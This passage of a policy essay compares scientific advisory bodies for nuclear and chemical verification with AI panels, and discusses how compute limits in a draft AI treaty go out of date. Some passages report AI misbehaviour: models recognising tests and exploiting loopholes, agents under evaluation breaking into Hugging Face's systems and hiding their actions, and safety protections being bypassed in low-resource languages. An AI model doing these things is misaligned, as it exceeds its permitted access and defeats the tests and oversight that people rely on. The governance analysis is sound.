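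It is unclear how either Director-General has responded to the two reports. The previous year's reply, OPCW's *Response to the Report of the Thirty-Ninth Session* (2025), is dated 67 days after that session. It supported the Board's main recommendations, such as holding technical workshops before the next review conference, and asked the Board to look into the misuse of pesticides. But it did not include a budget or assign tasks to particular staff. The 2015 reply to the verification group stated who should carry out each recommendation. The forensics and AI reports need a similar reply, because their 35 recommendations range from buying software to persuading governments to share secrets, and many are addressed only to "the OPCW" or "the Secretariat".

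Lack of money may now be the greater obstacle. On 23 November 2026 Dallafior told member states in The Hague that the OPCW was missing a quarter of its annual budget of 83 million euros. Deutsch (2026), in *US arrears leave chemical weapons watchdog facing budget crisis*, reported that this was largely because the United States had not paid its full contribution for the year. Dallafior told staff that operational activities would pause in December, and work on destroying banned munitions in Syria might have to stop temporarily. Koblentz (2026), in *Chemical Security Is National Security*, had warned a month earlier that the United States had halted funding for finding and destroying chemical weapons.

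Voluntary contributions pay for the working groups, so the shortfall does not directly stop them. But the United States was one of the two sponsors that both groups thanked, and a government that is behind on its compulsory dues may not be a reliable donor. Other donors have concentrated on Syria. The Sussex Harvard Information Bank lists 13 press releases that the OPCW issued between December 2025 and early March 2026 to announce contributions. Eight of the headlines mention Syria, and none mentions the Scientific Advisory Board.

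Carrying out the advice would cost more than producing it. Data scientists need salaries every year, and the AI group noted that similar declaration systems elsewhere had needed substantial upfront investment. The forensics group asked the OPCW to help laboratories find funding for joint research. The OPCW is suspending operations, so it is unlikely to make any of this a priority, even if the advice is sound.

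### SAGSI and the IAEA's own AI

The AI group's report also shows how little outsiders can learn about SAGSI's current work. Much of the group's advice on declarations came from the IAEA, and Paul Schneeweiss of the IAEA spoke at the group's third meeting. The report describes the IAEA's AI tools for processing states' reports, its in-house chatbot, and its rule that people make every decision important to verification.

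These tools change how the IAEA evaluates information from states, so they fall within SAGSI's remit. But it is unclear whether the IAEA asked SAGSI about them, what SAGSI advised if it did, or whether any SAGSI members work for companies that sell AI. SAGSI may have examined the tools more thoroughly than the OPCW's experts did, but governments without a national in SAGSI would still learn more about AI in nuclear safeguards from the OPCW's published report than from SAGSI.

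## 2023 to 2026: scientific panels for AI, and what proposed AI verification bodies say about advice

The OPCW's AI group could advise an organisation with a treaty, inspectors and laboratories. Most expert bodies that study AI itself have no such organisation to advise. The International AI Safety Report and the United Nations' scientific panel write for governments in general. A third body, in the European Union, advises a regulator that can investigate companies.

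SAGSI and the SAB can recommend a specific change to a director general, who can often make it. The test for the AI bodies is likewise whether they can recommend a specific change in how someone checks AI systems, and whether the recipient could make it.

| | International AI Safety Report | UN panel | EU panel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | More than 100, led by one chair | 40 | Up to 60 |
| Who chooses them | The chair chooses the writers; governments nominate reviewers | General Assembly, from the Secretary-General's list | European Commission |
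| Output | A report about once a year | An annual report and briefs on single topics | Alerts and advice |
| Can it recommend a specific change of method? | No | No | Yes |
| Who could make the change | Each government separately | Each government separately | European Commission |

### The International AI Safety Report

The report grew out of the AI Safety Summit that Britain hosted at Bletchley Park in November 2023. Governments there wanted a shared account of the evidence, and Britain commissioned the Canadian computer scientist Yoshua Bengio to lead the work. An interim version came out in May 2024, the first full report in January 2025, and the second, by Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in February 2026.

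A writing team of more than 30 people drafts the text. Outside specialists review it first, followed by an Expert Advisory Panel nominated by governments and international organisations. Companies including Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI also comment. None of these reviewers can block a passage. The UK government's *International scientific report on advanced AI safety principles and procedures* gave the chair the final decision on the first report's scope, writers and wording, and the team behind the second had full discretion over its content. Where experts disagree, the procedures call for an objective account of the debate, and the report can record dissenting views, according to the UK government's *International AI Safety Report* (2024).

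Many of the nominees are officials. The July 2025 list, in a UK government notice also titled *International AI Safety Report*, includes a lawyer from the US Commerce Department and the chief scientific adviser of Britain's science ministry. SAGSI's members have similar government ties, but they write their group's advice, whereas these nominees comment on a text written by others. The 2026 edition names 29 countries with nominees. The United States is not among them, although the list is not presented as complete.

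In the Safety Report, Bengio and colleagues write that reliable safety testing before release has become harder, because models more often recognise that they are being tested and exploit loopholes in the tests. An inspector who relied on such tests would be like one checking a plutonium store whose operator knew in advance which cans would be opened. SAGSI or the SAB could respond to such a finding by proposing a different test, but the Safety Report makes no specific policy recommendations, so each government has to decide for itself how to respond.

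The report's institutional home is also provisional. Britain's AI Security Institute provides the secretariat with Mila, a research institute in Quebec. The UK government (2025) agreed with the participating countries to keep providing it until they settle on a long-term international home.

### The UN panel and its limits

In September 2024 UN members agreed to create the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI. They settled its terms 11 months later in resolution 79/325, the UN General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025). The panel has 40 members, who serve in a personal capacity for three years. They produce one summary report a year, and shorter "thematic briefs" when they think them necessary.

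The mandate keeps the panel from working on inspection methods. The panel assesses existing research and does none of its own. Its reports must be "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive", so it can report that a test is unreliable but cannot tell anyone to replace it. The resolution gives it no right to demand documents, question companies or examine a model. The resolution also confines the panel to non-military matters, so the panel has left out military aspects when addressing the misuse of AI for chemical and biological weapons. An international agreement on AI might well cover subjects that the panel has to avoid.

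Selection was more open than at either of the older bodies. Anyone could answer a public call for candidates, though the Secretary-General had to give due consideration to governments' nominees. No more than two members may share a nationality or an employer. UN Secretary-General Guterres said in *Newly Appointed Panel on Artificial Intelligence Will Provide Rigorous, Independent, Scientific Insight* that more than 2,600 people applied or were nominated, and three UN bodies reviewed them. That is about 65 candidates for each seat, compared with about five nominees for each seat on the first SAB.

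Candidates had to disclose financial, professional and personal interests that might affect their impartiality, and members have to keep these disclosures up to date. The resolution does not require the UN to publish the disclosures, but it does require publication of donations to the panel, which so far have come from Germany, Japan, Spain and the Omidyar Network Fund.

The General Assembly appointed the panel's members on 12 February 2026 by 117 votes to 2. The United States asked for a recorded vote and voted against, as did Paraguay. Tunisia and Ukraine abstained. According to the UN's account of the meeting, the American representative called the panel a "significant overreach of the UN's mandate and competence". Ukraine supported the panel but objected to the Russian member, citing the member's close links with Russian institutions, including a large state-owned bank.

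Each country had one vote, so the overwhelming margin does not reflect how AI computing power is distributed. The panel later reported an estimate that the United States has 75 percent of the computing power in the world's 500 leading AI supercomputers, and China 15 percent. Any inspections of large AI systems would therefore take place largely in the United States, which voted against the panel, although two Americans serve on it.

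### A dispute over independence

In June 2026 Tony Oweke, who had negotiated for a bloc of 134 developing countries, described the talks in the Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance*. The bloc wanted governments to have a limited channel for guiding the panel's administration, and more say in nominations. Richer countries opposed any channel that might let governments influence the panel. The two sides could not agree on detailed principles, so they adopted a vague resolution that does not explain how the panel should set its rules of procedure.

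After the vote in February, Britain urged the new members to agree on how they would write reports, use evidence and handle disagreements, and to publish the result. The SAB's rules have covered much of this since 1998.

On the UN's climate and biodiversity panels, governments help choose the questions, comment on drafts and approve the summaries for policymakers, while experts remain responsible for the evidence. Oweke points out that this takes time, with a cycle of climate reports lasting six to seven years and one on biodiversity about three. During the negotiations over the AI panel, the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI Input* (2025) suggested a compromise in which an "AI Advisory Council" would review the panel's annual report and could add footnotes. The General Assembly did not adopt this proposal. The AI panel's co-chairs brief the Assembly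 up to twice a year and hear its views, but no government approves the report.

Both sides wanted to protect the panel from large technology companies. Still, four of the 40 members work mainly for big American technology firms, according to the Council on Foreign Relations. That is a much smaller share than on the OPCW's AI group. The UN panel also advises on a much wider range of questions, few of which involve choosing a product.

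Staff have less influence over the UN panel than IAEA staff have over SAGSI. The people who help draft the panel's reports answer to the panel on content, and the UN cannot review or change its findings. The panel's future is less secure than SAGSI's, because the General Assembly may reconsider its terms during the session that begins in September 2027, before the members' terms end in February 2029.

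### What the UN panel has published

The UN Independent International Scientific Panel on AI first met in March 2026 and published its first report on 1 July, after one three-day meeting in person and more than 60 online. The *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026) covers subjects from farming to child safety, so only a small part of it is relevant to inspection. The panel expects to produce its first comprehensive report in 2027.

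The preliminary report contains some findings that a verification body could use. The panel concluded that evaluators should test the whole system people use, including its tools, surroundings and users, rather than the model alone. Tests of a single AI agent, a system that pursues goals with little supervision, also cannot reveal risks that arise when several agents interact. An inspector who tested a model alone in a laboratory could therefore miss much of what it does in practice. The panel did not describe a better way to inspect, and its mandate gave it little room to do so.

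The panel also found more than 40 types of instrument for governing AI, from laws to company codes, but little evidence about how well they work. Some have no means of measurement, and others measure only inputs, which is like counting IAEA inspectors' visits without asking whether the inspectors could have detected a diversion. The panel noted that nobody has turned "human oversight" into a measurable requirement. SAGSI did that kind of work for "timely detection" in the 1970s.

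Annual reports are slow for this field. The panel cites a study in which the length of certain software tasks that leading systems can complete doubled every four to seven months. At that rate, the length would increase by a factor of 3.3 to 8 between annual reports, and a method might no longer suit the latest systems after a year.

The panel addresses this problem with thematic briefs. In summer 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was evaluating broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. On 21 September, the UN Independent International Scientific Panel on AI released a brief on the incident, which it summarised in *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026). The panel's immediate lesson was that basic cybersecurity practices had been overlooked, but it was more worried that current training methods can lead agents to adopt goals of their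 own, knowingly break safety instructions and hide what they do.

The panel doubted whether safeguards designed today would still work once AI agents could understand them and plan around them. The same doubt applies to inspection methods. Nuclear inspectors have to allow for states that hide material, but inspectors of AI may also have to allow for systems that try to avoid detection themselves. The panel pointed to practices in aviation, medicine and cybersecurity, such as incident reporting and independent scrutiny, but warned that these might not be enough.

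The brief came out in the same season as the incident, whereas the OPCW's AI group took more than a year to report. But the panel issued it as an advance unedited version, and Oweke notes that briefs get less scientific scrutiny than annual reports. The panel also had to rely on evidence others had gathered. An advisory group inside a verification body could ask the inspectors for their records.

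Later briefs need not concern safety. The UNIN's *Thematic Brief on AI Capacity-Building* of 20 November 2026 describes one on helping countries build AI expertise, a subject that China had asked the panel to treat as a core issue. One point in that brief is relevant to inspectors. Users can get around safety protections more easily in some languages with little training data, so a model could pass a test given only in English and still be unsafe in another language.

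Agreement between the UN panel and the Safety Report is weaker confirmation than agreement between independent bodies would be, because some of the same people work on both. Bengio chairs the Safety Report and co-chairs the UN panel. Balaraman Ravindran, India's nominee to review the Safety Report, is also on the UN panel, as are two of the report's senior advisers, Teresa Ludermir and Bernhard Schölkopf. The UN panel also cites the Safety Report.

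### The EU panel and a threshold that can move

The European Union's AI Act, which became law in 2024, connects scientific advice to enforcement. It provides for a scientific panel of experts, chosen by the European Commission, who must be independent of AI providers. In 2025 the Commission capped the panel at 60 members.

The panel can send a "qualified alert" to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises general-purpose AI models. It can do so if it suspects that a model poses a concrete risk across the EU or belongs in the Act's strictest category, models with "systemic risk". The Commission can then request information from the company or evaluate the model, but an alert does not oblige it to do either. The panel also helps develop tools and methods for evaluating models, and the Commission can appoint panel members to carry out an evaluation. The panel, like SAGSI, can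 therefore recommend new tests to the people who would use them.

The Act also sets a threshold somewhat like a significant quantity. It presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 calculations. Such a threshold becomes outdated as methods improve. If developers halved the computation needed for a given ability each year, a model with an ability that once took 10^25 calculations would need only 1.25 × 10^24 after three years, one-eighth of the threshold, and the presumption would no longer cover it.

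The Commission can change the threshold without a new law by adopting a "delegated act". The act takes effect unless the European Parliament or the Council, where the member governments sit, objects within three months. Either can extend this period by another three months. The panel can advise on classifying models, but the Commission decides.

Silence counts as consent under this procedure, as it does under the one for the chemical treaty's Schedules. But the Commission can act on its experts' advice without waiting for a state to propose the change, and governments have to organise to stop it. EU members have already given the Commission power to make and enforce rules within a shared legal system, whereas states that distrust each other would probably give an international inspectorate less freedom.

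### A possible international AI agency

The UN has also considered an international AI agency with inspectors. In October 2023 the Secretary-General convened the High-level Advisory Body on AI, whose terms of reference allowed it to make detailed recommendations on the functions, form and timetable of a new agency. Its report, *Governing AI for Humanity* (2024), did not recommend one. Consultations had convinced the body's members that nobody had yet made the case for an agency with powers of verification and enforcement, and that states had little interest in an expensive new organisation.

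The advisory body proposed arrangements lighter than an agency, including the scientific panel. It said states might want an agency if developers were likely to create AI that nobody could control or contain, if investigators could not trace some systems to a responsible person, company or state, or if AI showed signs of "superintelligence". It suggested that the scientific panel could commission research on the question, but states would decide whether to begin a formal process.

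The panel's 2026 brief shows how hard it may be to tell when such a point has arrived. Bengio said that the three conditions for losing control (a misaligned goal, the ability to pursue it and an environment that allowed it) had come together "in a real system, not a laboratory". But people stopped the incident, and the panel did not predict a severe loss of control. A government could cite the brief as evidence either that the time for an agency has come or that existing controls are still adequate.

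The advisory body listed six functions that an agency might have:

- developing safety standards and norms;
- monitoring AI systems that could threaten international peace and security or cause grave breaches of human rights or humanitarian law;
- investigating reports of incidents and misuse;
- verifying that states keep their obligations;
- coordinating emergency responses and accountability;
- promoting cooperation on peaceful uses.

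Most of these would require working methods. To verify a limit on training, for example, inspectors would have to know which computers to check, how to estimate the computation a model had used, and how large a discrepancy to treat as suspicious. The advisory body did not specify who would write these methods, who could revise them, whose advice the agency would need, or when states could object. It also did not describe a director general or a governing board. These omissions are understandable in a few pages on an agency it was not recommending, but they leave open the matters on which SAGSI and the SAB have had the most influence.

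The advisory body mentioned the SAB as an example of continued scientific assessment under a treaty, but did not discuss how the SAB's advice reaches inspectors. It did not mention SAGSI in its discussion of an agency, even though the IAEA is one of its main models.

Its proposal for an "AI standards exchange" comes closer to providing a way to revise methods. Standards organisations, companies, civil society groups and members of the scientific panel would maintain a register of definitions and standards for measuring AI systems, debate the quality of those standards and identify gaps. Three groups of standards bodies had published 117 AI standards by mid-2024, yet they had no agreed definitions of basic terms such as "safety" and "transparency". The exchange could help an agency choose its measurements. But it would have no authority over inspectors, and companies would help judge standards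 that inspectors might later use to test those companies' products.

The advisory body also drew on organisations that update rules without amending a treaty. In civil aviation, government and industry experts develop safety standards, and countries can restrict access to their markets for those that don't meet them. The Financial Action Task Force, which the G7 countries created in 1989 to combat money laundering, has no treaty. Its members review one another, and a poor review damages a country's reputation. The advisory body credits this flexible structure with helping the task force respond when terrorist financing became a concern.

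Both examples suggest that rules can change quickly when they are kept outside a treaty, as the IAEA's Safeguards Criteria were. The examples are less useful for finding a secret project. An airline has a reason to show that it meets the standard, because it wants foreign airports to accept its aircraft, but a state training a prohibited model has no such reason. An agency looking for such a project would need to be able to change its inspection methods as fast as developers found ways around them. The advisory body warned that weapons based on AI are likely to be neither expensive to build nor difficult to hide, unlike the weapons the IAEA was set up to prevent.

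## Whether an AI verification body needs a standing advisory group

One draft treaty would create an AI verification body without outside advisers. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes a worldwide halt to the training of more capable AI. The paper comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a group that fears AI could cause human extinction. Under the draft, an Executive Council, at first just the United States and China, would make policy. A Coalition Technical Body under a Director-General would inspect data centres, test models and propose new limits. The Technical Body's own officials would do the reviewing that SAGSI does for the IAEA and the SAB does for the OPCW.

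The main arguments for adding a group of outside advisers come from the nuclear and chemical record, while most of the arguments against it start from how AI differs from those fields.

### The case for outside advisers

Treaty terms need technical values. The draft bans any "training run" of more than 10^24 calculations and requires inspectors' approval for runs above 10^22. It defines a training run as any computing process that uses search or learning to adjust a model's parameters, the numbers that determine its behaviour. These terms are far more exact than "significant quantities" was in 1972, but inspectors would soon have to interpret them.

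A developer can have a large existing model produce the material used to train a new one. *The least understood driver of AI progress*, an essay from the research organisation Epoch AI, gives the example of DistilBERT, a small model that kept 97 percent of its teacher's capabilities with 3 percent of the computing. Read literally, the draft would count only the 3 percent, because producing the material does not adjust any parameters. If inspectors also counted some of the teacher's computing, they would need a rule for dividing it among all the models trained on its output.

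Carlson lists interpreting such terms among SAGSI's first tasks, so giving this work to outsiders has a nuclear precedent. Staff or negotiators could also do it. Scher and colleagues chose the numbers in their draft themselves, called them best guesses and left many details to annexes. But governments that distrust one another will ask who chose each number and why, and officials who also enforce the number are badly placed to answer.

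The staff's methods also need checking. Under the draft, the Technical Body would choose how to test models, run the tests, and use the results to decide whether the limits should change. IAEA staff were in a similar position in the early 1980s, when they applied a standard they had written. Carlson describes SAGSI as a peer reviewer and a think tank that anticipates problems.

SAGSI did not, however, get the IAEA to deal with its biggest problem in time. *Case Study*, von Knebel's history of IAEA safeguards written to draw lessons for AI, describes the reforms as responses to a series of failures and notes that Iraq was in theory fully compliant by the standards of 1990. SAGSI still contributed to the reforms by giving the IAEA specific measures to adopt in 1993. An AI verification body may not be able to wait for failures to prompt reform, since Scher and colleagues think a single failure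 could be the last. Iraq is better evidence that a director general should not control what the advisers examine than that advisers only tidy up after scandals.

Governments may also accept a change more readily if their own experts have taken part. In Carlson's account, a conclusion that a state has hidden nothing always depends partly on judgement, so states must understand how inspectors look for signs of hidden work, trust them to do it to a proper standard, and believe that they use their judgement in a disciplined way. An AI verification body would need the same trust when it reported that nobody was secretly training a banned model. The draft gives the United States and China everything the Technical Body learns, while other parties might see only summaries of test results. Advisers from several other countries would give their governments some way to judge the methods.

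The nuclear record on this point is less encouraging than Carlson's account. SAGSI's private advice did not visibly reassure the governments that objected to the state-level concept in 2012. Governments without a member in the group need to be able to read its advice.

### How fast a fixed limit goes out of date

The hardest objection to answer is that an advisory group may be too slow. The OPCW's AI group reported just under 22 months after the SAB recommended creating it. In that time, a fixed limit on training compute, like the EU's threshold, would restrain developers less and less as their methods improved.

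If the computing needed for a given capability halves every h months, a limit left alone for t months admits systems 2^(t/h) times stronger in "effective computing". That is, they would have needed 2^(t/h) times as much computing when the limit was set. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, estimated h at about 8 months from models of 2012 to 2023. After 22 months this gives

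2^(22/8) = 2^2.75 ≈ 6.7

Such a system is not necessarily 6.7 times as capable, but the difference is enough to weaken the limit. Scher and colleagues put training at about 4 × 10^24 calculations for DeepSeek-R1 and 5 × 10^24 for gpt-oss-120B, two models released in 2025. Their limit of 10^24 would have ruled out both. After 22 months, a developer could train models as good as these without exceeding it. To keep the limit as strict as it was at the start, the Technical Body would have to cut it to about 1.5 × 10^23.

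Newer estimates of h vary widely. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (October 2026) lists a halving time of 8.4 months, though this figure also rests on models released by 2023. Epoch AI's best guess, from February 2026, is that the computing needed falls tenfold each year. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* estimates a 60-fold yearly fall with one way of averaging its data and a 16-fold fall with another. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* gives the slowest of these estimates, a halving time of about 13 months, by holding the amount of computing fixed.

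The table applies these estimates to a delay of 22 months and a delay of 64 days, the time the SAB took to advise on new nerve agents in 2018. The ranges in brackets come from the sources and are 95 percent intervals for the October paper and 80 percent intervals for Epoch AI. The multiples use unrounded rates.

| Estimate | Halving time in months | Effective computing after 22 months | After 64 days |
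|---|---|---|---|
| Forethought | 13 | 3.2 times | 1.1 times |
| *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* | 8.4 (4.5 to 14.3) | 6.1 times (2.9 to 30) | 1.2 times (1.1 to 1.4) |
| Ho and colleagues | 8 | 6.7 times | 1.2 times |
| Epoch AI | 3.6 (2.1 to 12) | 68 times (3.6 to 1,300) | 1.5 times (1.1 to 2.0) |
| MIRI, higher figure | Just over 2 | About 1,800 times | 2.0 times |

Epoch AI acknowledges in its essay that the evidence is weak. Developers often do not disclose how much computing they used, and a different statistical assumption can change some estimates almost tenfold. An AI verification body could not simply look up h, so it would need an expert group to keep estimating it.

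A treaty might slow the trend. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) attributes most of the gains between 2017 and 2023 to two innovations that help more as the amount of computing grows. Developers held below a fixed computing limit would benefit less from such innovations. Scher and colleagues would also restrict research into more efficient training. Limits on computing alone would not be enough, however. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) examines 36 innovations used in two advanced models. Half would still have been possible if nobody had been allowed more than eight H100s, a widely used AI chip.

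Greater efficiency also makes small groups of chips more dangerous. The draft leaves groups of up to 16 H100s unmonitored. Running at half their maximum speed, 16 H100s would take four years to perform 10^24 calculations. If training became 6.7 times as efficient, they could produce an equally capable model in about seven months. At Epoch AI's best guess for 22 months of progress, they would need three weeks. Barnett (2026), in *The Closing Window*, warns that limits on computing would probably stop working altogether if efficiency kept improving for long enough. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) concludes that inspectors must monitor more computing over time, or a great deal from the start.

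Delay could also undermine the agreement itself. A 2023 study by Baker, cited by the economist Gan, stresses quick detection and updating rules as technology changes. Gan's *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) models a pause between two rival powers in which the chips available to both keep increasing, so a country that cheats can catch up sooner and its rival has less time to react. With Gan's illustrative numbers, deterring cheating costs more than the pause is worth after 18.9 months, before a 22-month study would be finished. But if monitoring cost half as much, the pause could last 31.8 months. Finding cheaper ways to inspect is part of SAGSI's remit, so good advice could extend the pause by longer than it took to prepare.

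The objection about speed is decisive against making every change wait for a long study, but weaker against a standing group that already has the data. The OPCW took about seven months just to get its AI group started, while the existing SAB answered a precise question about nerve agents in 64 days. By most of the estimates in the table, a limit would become only slightly less effective in 64 days.

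The draft lets the Director-General change a limit immediately if inaction would pose a security risk. The change lapses after 30 days unless the Executive Council approves it, and each Council member has a veto. Advisers could examine the change during those 30 days. That is less than half the time the SAB took in 2018, so they would need the staff's evidence on the first day.

### Expertise, secrets and in-house staff

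Few people know how to build the most advanced AI, and most of them work for a handful of companies in the United States and China. Scher and colleagues estimate that the leading companies have about 5,000 technical staff, perhaps hundreds of whom are critical to the most advanced work. Advisers with current knowledge would often have to judge rules that affected their own employers, as some members of the OPCW's AI group did.

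The Technical Body, however, would have to recruit its staff from the same small pool, so this objection applies to in-house experts too. A halt might also leave many researchers looking for work, making it easier to find advisers with recent experience and no current employer. But the draft provides for inspectors to interview former AI researchers and monitor their employment, so some of the best advisers would be people under monitoring.

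Advice to a verification body could also help a state or company cheat. In nuclear verification, the concern is lists of weak measurements. In AI, even explaining why a limit had to fall tenfold could be dangerous, because the explanation might describe the training method responsible. The draft would forbid anyone from publishing that kind of research.

The OPCW dealt with a similar problem in 2018 by withholding the SAB's advice on nerve agents and publishing a summary of about a page. An AI group could publish the value it recommended, the date and how confident its members were, and keep the method confidential. Governments without access would still have to take part of the reasoning on trust, but they would also have to do so if the staff worked alone, and with less information.

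Strong in-house staff might make outsiders unnecessary. Under the draft, developers would have to give the Technical Body all their training code and data before starting a run above 10^22 calculations and, on request, copies of the model during training. Outsiders who met twice a year could not match that knowledge. Even the OPCW's outside advisers on AI recommended hiring data scientists to its staff.

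If an AI verification body could afford either staff or an advisory group, but not both, it should hire the staff. But an advisory group costs little compared with an inspectorate, and staff who know a system in detail can still miss a mistaken assumption that all their colleagues share. IAEA staff assumed for years that each state's first report was complete. Outside advisers can also miss such mistakes, as SAGSI's record before 1991 shows, but they have a better chance of catching them if they can choose their own questions and see the evidence.

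### Three other arrangements

Governments could also do the technical work through their own delegates, as they do in Working Group B of the organisation set up to verify the nuclear test ban. The organisation's Preparatory Commission dates from November 1996, and its members are the 187 states that have signed the treaty, which is not yet in force (CTBTO, 2025). NORSAR, a Norwegian research institute that attends the meetings, describes Working Group B as both a technical group and one of the organisation's governing bodies. Delegates discuss how to run and improve a network of about 300 monitoring stations, and the staff report to them directly. At the 67th session, in 2026, for example, the head of the secretariat presented a report on six months of verification work, according to a statement by the European Union's diplomatic service, the EEAS.

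Every signatory can take part, which avoids SAGSI's problem of informing only the countries that have a member but makes the committee less independent. An American cable from 2009, published in Scoop's *Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban Treaty (CTBT)*, reports that the US delegation "executed guidance" at the 33rd session. Talks on the manual for on-site inspections take up 83 paragraphs of the cable. Judging by the session numbers, the committee meets about twice a year. A similar committee could negotiate the yearly revision of an AI inspection manual, but would be too slow to deal with a sudden advance in training methods.

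The Montreal Protocol, which protects the ozone layer, sets a timetable for expert advice. According to UNEP, the UN Environment Programme, the parties adopted the first terms of reference for the Technology and Economic Assessment Panel in 1989. The panel carries out tasks set by the Protocol and answers questions from the parties' meetings. The 2012 version of UNEP's *Terms of reference of the Technology and Economic Assessment Panel* allows the panel to make technical recommendations when the parties specifically request them. An earlier version, in UNEP's *Annex V*, mentioned only technical information. Under both versions, the panel may not recommend policy or judge national plans.

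The Protocol's expert panels publish major assessments every four years, and the International Institute for Sustainable Development (IISD) describes the panels as the foundation for negotiations. Their advice therefore reaches governments when they are preparing to make decisions, which was not true of much of the SAB's advice. AI would need a much shorter cycle, though. With a halving time of 8 months, effective computing would grow 64-fold in four years and 2.8-fold in one. If governments reviewed the limits every three months, it would grow only 1.3-fold between reviews.

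The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 has neither inspectors nor an agreed scientific body. Negotiators worked on an inspection protocol until 2001, but according to The Trench, even their final draft postponed the decision on whether to create a scientific board. States set up a working group in 2022 whose tasks include recommending a way to review science and technology.

CBW Events' *The Ninth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026) reports that delegates at the August 2026 talks had provisionally agreed that experts on the proposed scientific body would serve as individuals, that states would receive annual reports, and that temporary working groups would be allowed. About 93.5 percent of the working group's full draft report had formal or informal agreement. But the working group decides by consensus, and no part of the report is binding until states accept all of it, including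 the parts on trade restrictions, aid and verification. A dispute about sanctions could therefore block the scientific body. Russia and Iran had raised objections at recent sessions, and only the United States had not agreed to the wording about geography and gender in choosing experts. The final session is scheduled for 7 to 11 December 2026.

States that want advisers for an AI agreement should provide for them in the treaty. The Chemical Weapons Convention's paragraphs on the SAB were vague, but they required governments to have a board.

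### Designing the group

The case for a standing group is good enough, provided that staff can act in an emergency without waiting for the group. How useful it would be depends on seven choices.

If the Executive Council chose the advisers by consensus, the United States and China could each block anyone, and other governments would have less reason to trust the result. The Director-General could choose faster, but the draft lets the Council appoint and dismiss the Director-General. A reasonable compromise would be for the Director-General to choose from an open call for candidates, like the one for the UN's AI panel, with limits on how many members could share a nationality or employer. Such limits would exclude some of the best-qualified people and invite arguments like the one in Geneva, where delegates debated whether the choice of experts should reflect geographical "distribution" or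 "representation".

The advisers should be able to open an inquiry themselves, which neither SAGSI nor the SAB is entirely free to do. Member states should be able to request inquiries too, though rivals might use them to harass each other. Requiring a third of the advisers to support an inquiry would filter out some requests made for that purpose, but it would also make it harder for a lone dissenter, who is sometimes right, to get a hearing.

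The group could publish its agenda and conclusions by default and describe weaknesses in inspection methods in a confidential annex. Governments would then know which questions the advisers had considered, even if they could not read all the evidence. The advisers should have a say in what goes in the annex, because if the staff decided alone, they could hide criticism of themselves.

The Director-General could reasonably be required to accept or reject each of the advisers' recommendations within 30 days, give reasons and assign the work to someone. The draft already sets deadlines for a government accused of a violation, which has 36 hours to acknowledge the complaint and five days to provide clarification. A deadline might produce hasty or formulaic replies, but the SAB's experience suggests that advice addressed to nobody in particular is easy to neglect. A stricter rule could put a recommendation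 into effect if no reply came in time, but that would give the advisers power they were not chosen to exercise.

The ozone panel accepts people with ties to the businesses concerned, and UNEP posts members' signed declarations of interest, which they renew every year. One co-chair's declaration for 2025 mentions frequent consulting for agencies that implement the Protocol and work with users of methyl bromide, a pesticide the Protocol controls. In a decision published by UNEP, the parties considered it essential to avoid "even the appearance" of a conflict.

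Declarations of interest depend on experts being honest. Delegates at the biological weapons talks asked what would happen to an expert who concealed an interest, but did not settle the question. Richard Guthrie, who writes the CBW Events reports, thinks experts take declarations seriously because a false one could ruin their reputations and future funding. This is probably true of most academics, but an employee of an AI company might have much more to gain from a lenient rule. Company employees should therefore also stay out of decisions that directly affect their employer.

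Advisers can check very little if they see only public information. The draft allows the Technical Body's staff to examine code and data at a developer's site under supervision, with a record of who looked at what. A few advisers with security clearance could work under the same rules. Companies would object to showing their code to a competitor's employee, so some of the most knowledgeable members would have to be denied this access. The group's reports should make clear that those members are endorsing conclusions without having seen the evidence.

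Neither SAGSI nor the SAB can set interim limits. Giving an AI advisory group that power would save time and might reduce political bargaining over the numbers. But a lower limit could cost companies and governments a great deal of money, and governments would fight harder over appointments if the advisers could impose one. It would be better to leave the emergency power with the Director-General, as the draft does, and require the advisers to publish an opinion before the 30 days expire. The United States or China could still veto the change, but would know that other governments had read the advice.

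The treaty could instead schedule a gradual reduction in the limit, at a rate the advisers recommend. With a halving time of 8.4 months, the limit would fall by about 8 percent a month. If Epoch AI's figure of 3.6 months were correct, permitted systems would still be 11 times stronger in effective computing after 22 months, compared with 68 times under a fixed limit. If the rate were too high, the treaty would gradually ban harmless work, so the Council would need the power to stop the reduction. If stopping it required consensus, a single veto could no longer keep an outdated limit in place.
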